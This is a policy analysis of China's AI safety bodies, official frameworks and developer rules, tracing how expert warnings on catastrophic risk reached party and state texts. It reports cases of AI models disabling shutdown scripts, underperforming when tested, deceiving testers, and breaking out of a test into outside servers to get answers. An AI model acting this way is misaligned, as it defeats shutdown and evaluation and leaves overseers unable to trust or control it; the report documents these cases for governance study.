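Andrew Yao gives the association scientific prestige. He runs Tsinghua's College of AI, received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024, and is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. Fu Ying leads the university's centre for international security and became the association's public champion, although the association's website did not list her when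 Singer and colleagues studied it. Zeng Yi, the only one of the four not based at Tsinghua, served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and has briefed the Security Council.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced their own institutes in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, which Chinese scientists and officials attended. In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese counterpart at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. The following month, the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Some people took the decision as a sign that the leadership might want an institute, although it did not mention one.

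Several groups then tried to become that institute. New organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purportedly represented a Chinese safety institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. At the United Nations in September, he showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA now uses.

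Yet Zeng's new Beijing institute was not among CnAISDA's founding members, and neither was a similar group in Shanghai, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The founders did keep Zeng in the group, and his other employer, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was a founding member. Zeng may have come up with the name and then lost the leading role to Tsinghua, or the name may already have been circulating among officials.

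By then the government had a diplomatic reason to settle the matter. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of a ten-member international network of AI safety institutes. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a member. DigiChina's researchers thought China's lack of an official institute was at least part of the reason, though the organisers may also have preferred to work with friendly countries.

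### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the event. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation to the summit, but an attendee described the delegation as low-key in Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*.

The association has eight founding members. Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are academic bodies. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are government-backed laboratories. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, are part of the MIIT system. The center's inclusion was surprising because it mostly serves industry and had played little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and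 colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for AI development among members more concerned with safety.

The body's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The launch document called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic risks, but it was addressed to the international community and contained no specific requests for Chinese companies.

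Fu Ying said CnAISDA had been "established with government support". An official from the NDRC, the economic planning agency, later confirmed this publicly. It remained unclear which agency, if any, supervised the association.

When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, so it had to rely on its members to test models. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. By comparison, the British institute had started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

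### What it has done since

In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety in the history of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Companies also renewed their voluntary safety pledges under CnAISDA's name, although DeepSeek did not take part. That autumn, AI Frontiers reported that the association still had no dedicated staff or budget and had taken "little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world.

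A year later CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening event at the same conference on testing and standards for frontier AI. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented the Tsinghua team's work on automated testing, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a model for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. The event was more technical than the 2025 panels, and the foreign attendance suggests that other governments find the association useful enough to send people.

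The work presented that evening, however, was the members' own. Three Tsinghua institutes were among the co-hosts, and one of them, the Institute for AI International Governance, published an account of the event, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The account describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" that represents China in dialogue with foreign institutes. It doesn't mention employees or funds, so it is unclear whether the association has acquired any since 2025. The association's declared role had not changed by July 2026, when it still offered a platform for dialogue and claimed no authority over Chinese developers.

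### Why a network suits the government

Making CnAISDA a network let the government avoid favoring one city or ministry. Beijing and Shanghai both had candidates, and the CAC, the MIIT and the science ministry all had a stake in AI policy. CnAISDA needed little more than a website and a list of members, while a new agency would have needed a parent ministry, money and legal powers, each of which would have caused a dispute.

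The network design also placed no burden on developers, since it gave China a counterpart to the foreign institutes without having to test its own companies' models before release. If the leadership later wants a real testing agency, it can give one of the members that role or create a new body. Canada and France had also chosen networks of existing institutions, so the design looked normal abroad.

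Triolo thinks convenience is not the only reason for this arrangement. China has often governed strategic technologies, such as semiconductors and quantum technology, through overlapping institutions that mix research, industrial policy and standards. He thinks the bodies are starting to specialise, with those in Shanghai building the systems for testing and those in Beijing working out which risks to test for. Foreigners kept asking when China would create its own version of the British institute, but it may divide that work among several bodies instead.

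That is a reasonable description of who does what, but specialisation doesn't determine who makes decisions. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it could tell the developer, the CAC or the MIIT, but no public rule obliges any of them to act on the finding. Triolo accepts that China has yet to combine these strengths into a trusted, independent national evaluator.

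In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the CnAISDA network, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The listing gives American researchers a reason to be wary of joint technical work with CnAISDA, though it does not forbid conversation.

### Members' other posts

The same few people appear on several of these bodies. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai are among the leaders featured on CnAISDA's website, and since March 2026 they have been chair and vice-chair of TC260's working group on AI safety. At CnAISDA events they can talk to foreign experts about how to test for loss of control, and at TC260 they can try to write such a test into a national standard, which the CAC might then use. Xue's link to the State Council and Zeng's seat on the science ministry's committee are other ways to reach policymakers.

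Singer and colleagues expected this, and thought CnAISDA's real effect would come through its members, whose standing rose with the successful launch. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the standing the members already had. Yao, Xue and Fu were prominent for years before 2025. Zhou's laboratory had built a major testing platform, which would be enough to explain why its director got the TC260 post. Crediting CnAISDA would require evidence that a member gained access or a position because of it.

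### How strong is the case for growing influence?

Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, call the creation of CnAISDA a significant victory for a small group that had long warned about catastrophic risks. Two months after CnAISDA's launch, at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, Xi called for early-warning and emergency systems. They think this suggests that the group may be influencing the leadership and helping to prepare for regulation.

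They attribute the government's support mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions, and describe the group's outlook as a minority position in a policy community that prioritizes growth. They wrote that it remained "definitively unanswered" whether the founders could use their new standing to shape domestic policy.

The study session is weaker evidence of CnAISDA's influence than its timing suggests. The Central Committee had already asked for a system to supervise AI safety seven months before CnAISDA existed. Chinese officials also use the language of early warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics, so anyone in the bureaucracy could have supplied it. CnAISDA's founders may well have influenced the leadership before 2025 through internal reports or conversations that outsiders can't see, but in that case the association would be a result of their influence rather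 than its cause.

The researchers also proposed the Shanghai conference of July 2025 as a test of how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and the companies repeated their pledges without DeepSeek. That autumn, the same three researchers concluded in AI Frontiers that safety remained secondary to development.

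The 2026 conference looked better for the founders. Xi gave the keynote for the first time, and Triolo called his remarks on safety groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that they "could have been written by me". But Graylin, who attended the conference and wrote in the same publication, heard from people close to the regulators that safety still mainly meant controlling information. Graylin thought proposals about loss of control over AI were unlikely to get far, but proposals to stop criminals from misusing it might.

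Both accounts rest on conversations at a conference, and they may describe different people. Triolo focused much of the time on the safety community, whose members are bound to notice their own progress. Graylin's contacts were closer to the people who enforce rules. If both accounts are right, the experts have influenced the leadership's language more than they have influenced the officials who would have to write it into regulations.

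### What an organisation chart can prove

A list of bodies and members is most useful for showing what those bodies cannot do. CnAISDA could not have tested a frontier model by itself in 2025, and a warning from Shanghai AI Laboratory would need a regulator's help to have legal force. The list also shows that experts at TC260 can advise the CAC more directly than experts on the science ministry's committee, who depend on one ministry persuading another.

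The chart gives much less information about who listens to these bodies. Some of the 178 committees in the earlier study had hardly any recorded meetings, and the family planning commission kept critics on its committee for years without taking their advice. An agency may give someone a seat as a reward for agreeing with it, or to keep a well-known critic inside the system. Someone without a seat may still have direct access to a minister.

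TC260 produced two drafts under the same regulator that treated long-term risks differently. An early draft of its technical standard for testing generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. According to Elmgren and Guest, TC260 then began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, whose first draft did not mention them.

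## From expert warnings to official texts on catastrophic AI risk

TC260 dropped long-term risks from its draft standard for generative AI, but it has written more about them each year in its safety governance frameworks. China's top leaders have also started to talk about AI escaping human control. Chinese scientists gave similar warnings years earlier, but the wording of the official texts only partly supports the conclusion that the leaders were listening to them.

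### Two timelines

The best-known Chinese warnings are statements that scientists signed with foreigners. In May 2023 Zeng Yi and other Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That October Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of a Tsinghua institute for AI research, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The group held its fifth meeting in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

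Zeng also co-led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), two reports for a group within the World Internet Conference. The most alarming official text is Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*.

| Date | Experts | Party and state |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms call for constant human control | |
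| May 2023 | Extinction-risk statement | |
| October 2023 | First International Dialogue, in Oxford | |
| January 2024 | | Premier Li Qiang calls human control a red line |
| March 2024 | Second dialogue, in Beijing, lists five red lines | |
| July 2024 | | Central Committee's Third Plenum calls for AI safety oversight |
| September 2024 | Third dialogue, in Venice | Safety governance framework 1.0 |
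| February 2025 | CnAISDA's Paris initiative | |
| April 2025 | | Politburo study session on AI |
| September 2025 | | Framework 2.0 |
| November 2025 | World Internet Conference group's first report | |
| April 2026 | Fifth dialogue, in London | |
| July 2026 | | Xi's speech in Shanghai |
| September 2026 | | Framework 3.0 |
| November 2026 | World Internet Conference group's second report | *Qiushi* essay |

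The two columns overlap more than the table suggests. Experts wrote the 2021 norms as members of a science ministry committee, so the norms were also a government document. Experts also help write the frameworks that TC260 publishes for the state.

### "Always under human control"

In the 2021 norms, Xue Lan's committee asked developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control", in the translation that Singer and colleagues quote. Xi said nearly the same thing in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The Chinese phrase, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, then appeared in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) and on the *Qiushi* website.

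The experts used the phrase almost five years before Xi's speech, but he may not have got it from them. Concordia AI noted that Li Qiang had already told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line. The idea is also very ordinary for a party that insists on controlling the army, the press and the internet, and it would hardly need experts to suggest it. An official could even have copied the phrase from the ministry's norms without knowing which expert had suggested it.

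The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, adds another difficulty. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It gave the term two meanings: a system stops working according to its rules or its users' wishes, or people lose the ability to steer it. The first meaning includes ordinary engineering problems, such as a software agent deleting the wrong files.

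At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao said that humans had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In framework 3.0, TC260 explains its principle of preventing loss of control partly by citing 智能体行为失控 (agents' behaviour getting out of control). This phrase covers both the deleted files and Yao's new species, so its use alone does not show that the drafters share his fear.

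### Copying itself and seeking power

Unusual ideas in official texts are better evidence of expert influence than common ones, because officials are less likely to have thought of them independently. At the Beijing dialogue in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines for AI: replicating itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people.

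Six months later TC260 published its first framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). According to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control. That scenario includes two of the five red lines, which makes it the closest match between the experts' statements and an early state text.

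TC260's earlier work makes the match less convincing. In a technical document of February 2024, a month before the Beijing dialogue, TC260 had already listed self-replication and deception among "long-term risks", so it cannot have first learned of them from the Beijing statement. Western researchers had discussed both ideas for years, and the drafters could read that literature as easily as Yao could. The scenario also refers to self-awareness, which is not on the scientists' list.

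The ideas also changed in form. The scientists had listed things that no AI system should do, whereas TC260 described something that might happen one day, which is not a rule that a developer can break.

TC260's later frameworks are more detailed. Framework 2.0 added a principle on preventing loss of control and the possibility that a model's intelligence could leap suddenly before it starts acquiring resources. Sheehan and Singer point to its warning that extremists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and to its proposal to keep sensitive material in those fields out of training data. For loss of control, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. These are recognisable engineering proposals, but 2.0 did not specify who would have to build them or how well they would have to work.

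In framework 3.0, TC260 treats part of the scenario as a current risk. It says that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text describes reported cases of models disabling shutdown scripts and deliberately performing worse when they noticed they were being tested. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and asks whether the speed and direction of its progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

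Framework 3.0 also refers directly to catastrophic AI risk. TC260 wants to "actively study" (积极研究) commonly accepted norms for responding to it, and in the same sentence makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

### Early warning without thresholds

CnAISDA presented its Paris initiative in English and Chinese, and Singer and colleagues reprint both versions. In the English version, the association proposed to "set early warning thresholds for AI systems" that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. A threshold is a definite point, such as a score on a test for dangerous knowledge, at which somebody has to act. In the Chinese version, the association proposed only to give early warning (进行预警) about such systems, with no mention of thresholds.

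About ten weeks later, at the Politburo session, Xi called for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk thought this language was closer to CnAISDA's than to that of earlier policy statements, and concluded that the thinking of experts such as Yao and Xue was resonating with the party's top leaders.

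In Chinese, the passages from CnAISDA's proposal and the Politburo readout share little more than 预警, the everyday word for early warning, though they look strikingly similar in English. The thresholds, the distinctive part of the proposal, appear in neither its Chinese version nor the readout.

The Third Plenum's decision offers a simpler explanation for Xi's wording. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and placed this among national and public safety concerns such as natural disasters and biological security. The decision did not specify which AI risks it meant. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and a party study guide urged more forward-looking prevention. A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily* and called for research on "frontier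 safety technology", but this was one official's reading.

Once the party had grouped AI with such dangers, its officials could apply the vocabulary they already used for floods and epidemics. Xue, one of CnAISDA's founders, may have contributed by another route, having lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. The scientists at the Venice dialogue had also proposed international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. Neither the lectures nor the proposal shows where Xi's speechwriters got the wording.

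The term "red line" has a similar history. Li Qiang used it two months before the Beijing dialogue published its list. CnAISDA later proposed building a scientific consensus on red lines, a softer step than naming them. In November 2026 the *Qiushi* website published an extract from Qing Yuan's essay that called for red lines nobody may cross (不可逾越的安全红线) but did not specify them. In the same sentence, the extract also called for governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

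Experts have meanwhile continued to recommend the more demanding version. In its 2026 report, Zeng's group at the World Internet Conference recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set capability thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. The listed contributors include Wei Kai and several colleagues from CAICT, as well as people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax.

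According to its explanatory note, the report represents no country's position. The group rates misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing than catastrophic risk, because they have already done considerable harm. It thinks the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. Officials who prefer to wait can therefore find some support even among the experts who want thresholds.

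### Who wrote the frameworks

The CAC guided all three frameworks, and TC260 published them, the second jointly with China's computer emergency response centre. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in framework 2.0 include leading research laboratories, universities, companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and the most influential technical organisations close to the government. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) similarly describes a government text drafted with research organisations and companies.

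Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names only two institutions that worked on framework 3.0, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. Both belong to the CAC system. Unnamed research institutes and companies also took part. The announcement names no individual drafters, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, or anyone from CnAISDA wrote the passages on catastrophic risk.

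Experts helped write these texts, but it is less clear that they brought an independent view to them, because the regulator convened the group and much of the most prominent language came from Xi. The first sentence of framework 3.0's preface repeats, word for word, a sentence from Xi's July speech that Qing Yuan quotes. The drafters then say they are seeking answers to the four "questions of the times" Xi raised in that speech.

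The passage on human control probably comes from the speech too. It covers laws, technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human control. The same wording appears in a *Qiushi* website commentary a week after the speech, in framework 3.0 in September and in the extract from Qing Yuan's essay in November. TC260's specialists most likely copied the passage from the general secretary, though someone who read the framework first might think they wrote it.

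Reports that look independent can also repeat official phrases. In April 2025 Xi called for a broadly accepted global governance framework and standards "as soon as possible". That November, the World Internet Conference group wrote in the preface to its first report that it hoped to establish "widely accepted governance frameworks and standards at the earliest opportunity". Similar wording in expert and official texts can therefore mean that the experts were following the state, as one would expect of people who want officials to read their work.

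### Who lectured the Politburo

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the Politburo's April 2025 study session, according to the readout reproduced in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Zheng, who works on computer vision and robotics and was once a chief scientist in the 863 programme, was not one of the four experts most closely associated with CnAISDA. As usual, state media did not publish the lecture.

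According to the ChinaTalk contributor, the lecture was unlikely to have changed anyone's mind because Party functionaries choose the speaker and work with them on the text until it suits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months, and there can be three rehearsals. The sessions usually settle and publicise a leader's view instead of introducing a new one.

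The contributor suggests that the party may have begun organising the session in January 2025, after models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the leadership. If so, planning started before CnAISDA's debut in February, although officials could have changed Xi's remarks at any point before April.

Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and noted that technology had caused disasters before. The contributor also cites Gao Wen, who in 2018 gave the Politburo its only earlier lecture on AI. Gao later co-wrote a paper, published in 2021, on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The contributor takes this as a sign that Xi's chosen experts worry about AI, but the paper came out after the lecture, so it cannot have been the reason for choosing Gao.

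Only one of the six paragraphs reporting Xi's remarks at the session deals with risk. The others cover subjects such as chips, industry, talent and China's international role.

### How the experts do on the four tests

Chinese experts made the largest claim, that AI could threaten human survival, before official texts did. Chinese scientists signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and Yao spoke of elimination in 2024. Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* did not appear until November 2026. It said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce goals people had not intended and even risks that threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage about an intelligence explosion eleven days later, so it was probably not an editorial slip. On red lines and self-replication,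 though, a premier or a regulator was on record before the dialogue's scientists published their list.

The wording test gives weaker evidence of expert influence. The human-control clause is close to the experts' wording, but such language is common. "Self-replication" and "power-seeking" are more unusual terms, but they came from an international literature available to everyone involved. "Intelligence explosion" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. The five prohibitions or the early-warning thresholds would be the best candidates for a distinctively expert contribution, but neither appears in the Politburo readout or the official accounts of Xi's speech.

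The state also had its own motives. Human control of AI suits a party that wants control in general, and warning of shared dangers supports China's claim to a leading role in global governance. The CAC benefits too, because each new risk in a framework expands what it can regulate. Officials might therefore have written much the same texts without the experts' warnings, though these motives don't rule out sincere concern about catastrophic risk.

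No drafter is known to have said publicly that an expert's warning led to a particular passage. The closest statement comes from an explainer by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that framework 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Hong was interpreting the finished document, not describing how it was drafted.

### Summits, laboratories, incidents and foreign models

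Foreign summits could explain the early part of the official timeline. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China joined other governments in declaring that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two months later, Li Qiang called human control a red line. Framework 1.0 was also partly diplomatic, since TC260 presented it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched a few weeks before Bletchley.

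But the summits cannot easily explain why the texts became more explicit afterwards. When France and India announced their AI safety institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. In Paris the next month, the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Official Chinese language on loss of control grew stronger just as foreign governments were losing interest. TC260 also released frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event. Sheehan and Singer concluded that 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it came with an English translation.

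Summits and experts also overlap as causes. Chinese scientists attended the Bletchley summit, and Zeng served on the advisory panel for the international scientific report that followed. These scientists may have influenced officials partly by bringing foreign ideas home, or by making it embarrassing for China to have nothing to say.

American laboratories probably contributed more to the evidence in the official texts than to their vocabulary. Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests in which models deceived people or got around their overseers, and TC260's box on unexpected behaviour is filled with similar cases. The companies' broader appeals have been less welcome. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. TC260 published framework 3.0 the same month and must have begun work on it earlier,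 so the call can hardly have prompted it.

Incidents best explain what was new in 2026. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Zhong Yan's commentary on the *Qiushi* website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), opened with "what humans have long worried about has finally happened". On whether AI could escape control, Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, gave Yann LeCun's opposing view, and retold the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. The commentary cited no Chinese scientists.

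That omission shows that a party outlet could warn about loss of control without citing Chinese experts. It doesn't prove that those experts were irrelevant, because Zhong also blamed the incident on America's light regulation, and foreign names suited that argument better. Framework 3.0 evidently refers to the same break-in, since its box mentions a model that escaped isolation and entered a real outside system to improve its test results.

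The incident is a poor explanation for Xi's speech, because OpenAI admitted responsibility only some days after the mid-July break-in and Xi spoke on the 17th. It also cannot explain frameworks 1.0 and 2.0, which predate it. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British testing environment, so officials who wanted to present loss of control as an American problem then had a Chinese case to explain.

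Fear of foreign models explains a different part of the texts, the passages on cyberattacks. The day before TC260 released framework 3.0, China's state security minister warned that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. The framework has a section on how AI lets attackers carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. The scientists at the London dialogue had already warned in April that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year. But the minister was worried about American models, which the security services would have been studying without any prompting from Yao. Because this fear is about people using AI against China, it does little to explain the passages about AI that nobody controls.

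The comparison supports only a limited claim about the experts' influence. They discussed human extinction, self-replicating systems and thresholds when few officials did, and some of them worked in institutions that helped draft the frameworks. When incidents and foreign models made officials worry, Chinese terms for the danger already existed. This probably made the texts of 2025 and 2026 more specific than they would otherwise have been, and may have made them appear earlier. There is little evidence that experts decided when the leadership would take up the subject, and Xi's phrasing now shapes what they write.

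There is even less evidence that expert warnings have led to binding obligations. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng describes framework 3.0 as a benchmark for regulators that is "not mandatory". Even the *Qiushi* essay, which warns about human survival, proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

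## What binds Chinese AI developers: laws, standards and pledges

No binding rule known to be in force in December 2026 requires Chinese developers to test whether a model could help with biological weapons or shows signs that it might escape control. The binding rules deal mostly with content and personal data. Frameworks, guidelines and pledges address catastrophic AI risk, but developers can't be fined for ignoring them.

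| Instrument | Legal force | Covers catastrophic AI risk? | Who checks, and the penalty | Experts' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding departmental rule | No, mainly content and data | The CAC and other agencies; penalties come from other laws | Scholars argued for lighter duties |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Law, but without new duties | Only in general terms | Nothing to check yet | Not public |
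| Science and technology ethics review, 2023 | Compulsory for institutions, on trial | Possibly, for some AI research | Ethics committees; penalties come from other laws | Experts review the projects |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Partly | No known check or penalty | Not public |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Voluntary | Yes | None | Institutes and companies helped to draft it |
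| GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI | Recommended standard, but used in approvals | No | The CAC, when it approves a service | Written through TC260 |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, 2025 | Voluntary | Mostly ordinary incidents | None | Written through TC260 |
| MIIT safety benchmark, July 2026 | Under construction | Not in the announced plan | A centre under the MIIT; no penalty announced | Companies and experts invited to help build it |

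### Getting a model approved

The 2023 rules on generative AI impose the heaviest requirements. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the process under GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025. The company needs documents showing that its training data was compliant, that it followed the data annotation rules, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks in five groups: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

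The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, but a company that wants approval has little choice about following it because the CAC can use it as a checklist.

None of the five groups covers how much a model could help a skilled attacker, or whether it would resist being shut down. But the standard contains numerical pass marks, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards for what a model can do. The CAC could add a test for dangerous biological knowledge using the kind of procedure it already has, but it would need a reason to add one and people who know how to run it.

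A larger gap is that approval comes late in a model's life. The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were not serving the public at the time broke out of a test and entered another company's servers. If the same accident happened in a Chinese developer's laboratory, the developer might be liable for the break-in under other laws, but training and testing the model without an assessment would not have broken the generative AI rules.

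Reported enforcement follows the same priorities as the rules. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in 检察日报, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, describes two cases. In August 2025, prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes. A month later, police penalised a training-data company that had processed people's faces without first assessing the effect on their privacy.

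A lawyer told the same newspaper that courts can use the 2023 rules to decide how much care a company should have taken. After a serious accident, a court might find a developer careless for skipping tests that its competitors ran, even if no rule required them. So far, too few Chinese developers publish such tests for them to count as normal practice.

### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics review

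The AI clause that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 mentions risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, but it gives developers no new duties, so regulators cannot punish them for breaching it. The clause may be useful for later rules. To require tests for catastrophic risk, the CAC would need a basis in higher law, and it could cite this clause. In an interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calls the clause a solid legal basis for keeping AI trustworthy, reliable and controllable. Other lawyers might doubt that such a general clause can support a specific and costly duty.

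Ethics review applies to research, so it can reach work that the generative AI rules miss. Under the 2023 trial measures, the institution's own ethics committee reviews some AI research, and then a second group of experts reviews it again. Experts have more formal power here than almost anywhere else in the system, because they judge individual projects. But the institution that wants the research done also appoints the first committee. The measures were written for all of science, including gene editing, and set no capability level at which work on an AI model must stop.

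### The guidelines on agents

In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency response team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. The MIIT, through its vulnerability database, warned that attackers could take it over. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security.

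In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over what an agent decides on its own. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

This is the closest Chinese regulators have come to telling developers to prevent loss of control, but it falls well short of that. The phrase is listed with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, which suggests the ordinary engineering meaning, such as an agent mishandling someone's files. The reported text sets no test, deadline or fine, so a developer that slightly improved its monitoring could reasonably claim to have complied.

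The order of events suggests that the OpenClaw episode sped up the guidelines, though officials may have been drafting them already. The experts' contribution is less clear. Technical staff at the response team and the MIIT wrote the warnings, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that misbehaved. The guidelines include similar measures, but officials who knew that an agent had deleted a mailbox would probably have proposed them without the alliance's advice. The toughest measure of the episode, the restriction on state bodies, applied to users and not to the developer.

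### Frameworks, emergency plans and a new benchmark

The safety governance frameworks cover catastrophic AI risk in the most detail, but they are not binding, and three versions in three years have not changed that. Wen Yuheng, the law professor who called version 3.0 a benchmark for regulators, told China Central Television that following it would also help companies win users' trust, according to excerpts in China Daily. This commercial reason to comply is probably weakest for risks that users never see.

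Written plans for AI emergencies have advanced faster. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which instructs officials, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025, TC260 issued emergency guidelines for companies that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The ten categories come from an existing standard on cybersecurity incidents, so they suit a model that has been hacked or tampered with better than one that acts against its developer.

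In July 2026 a research centre under the MIIT began building a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will test for 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654 also has 31 risks in five groups, so the benchmark is most likely meant to check models against that standard. The notice lists industrial compliance among the benchmark's purposes.

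The centre invited companies and experts to help, but applications were apparently due the day after the notice appeared, which favours organisations that already knew about the project. The centre also chose a more conservative set of risks than it had to. CAICT, another body under the MIIT, had added deception and loss of control to its own benchmark five months earlier. The ministry therefore already had a model for testing these risks, but the centre's announced plan does not use it.

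### Three years of plans for a general AI law

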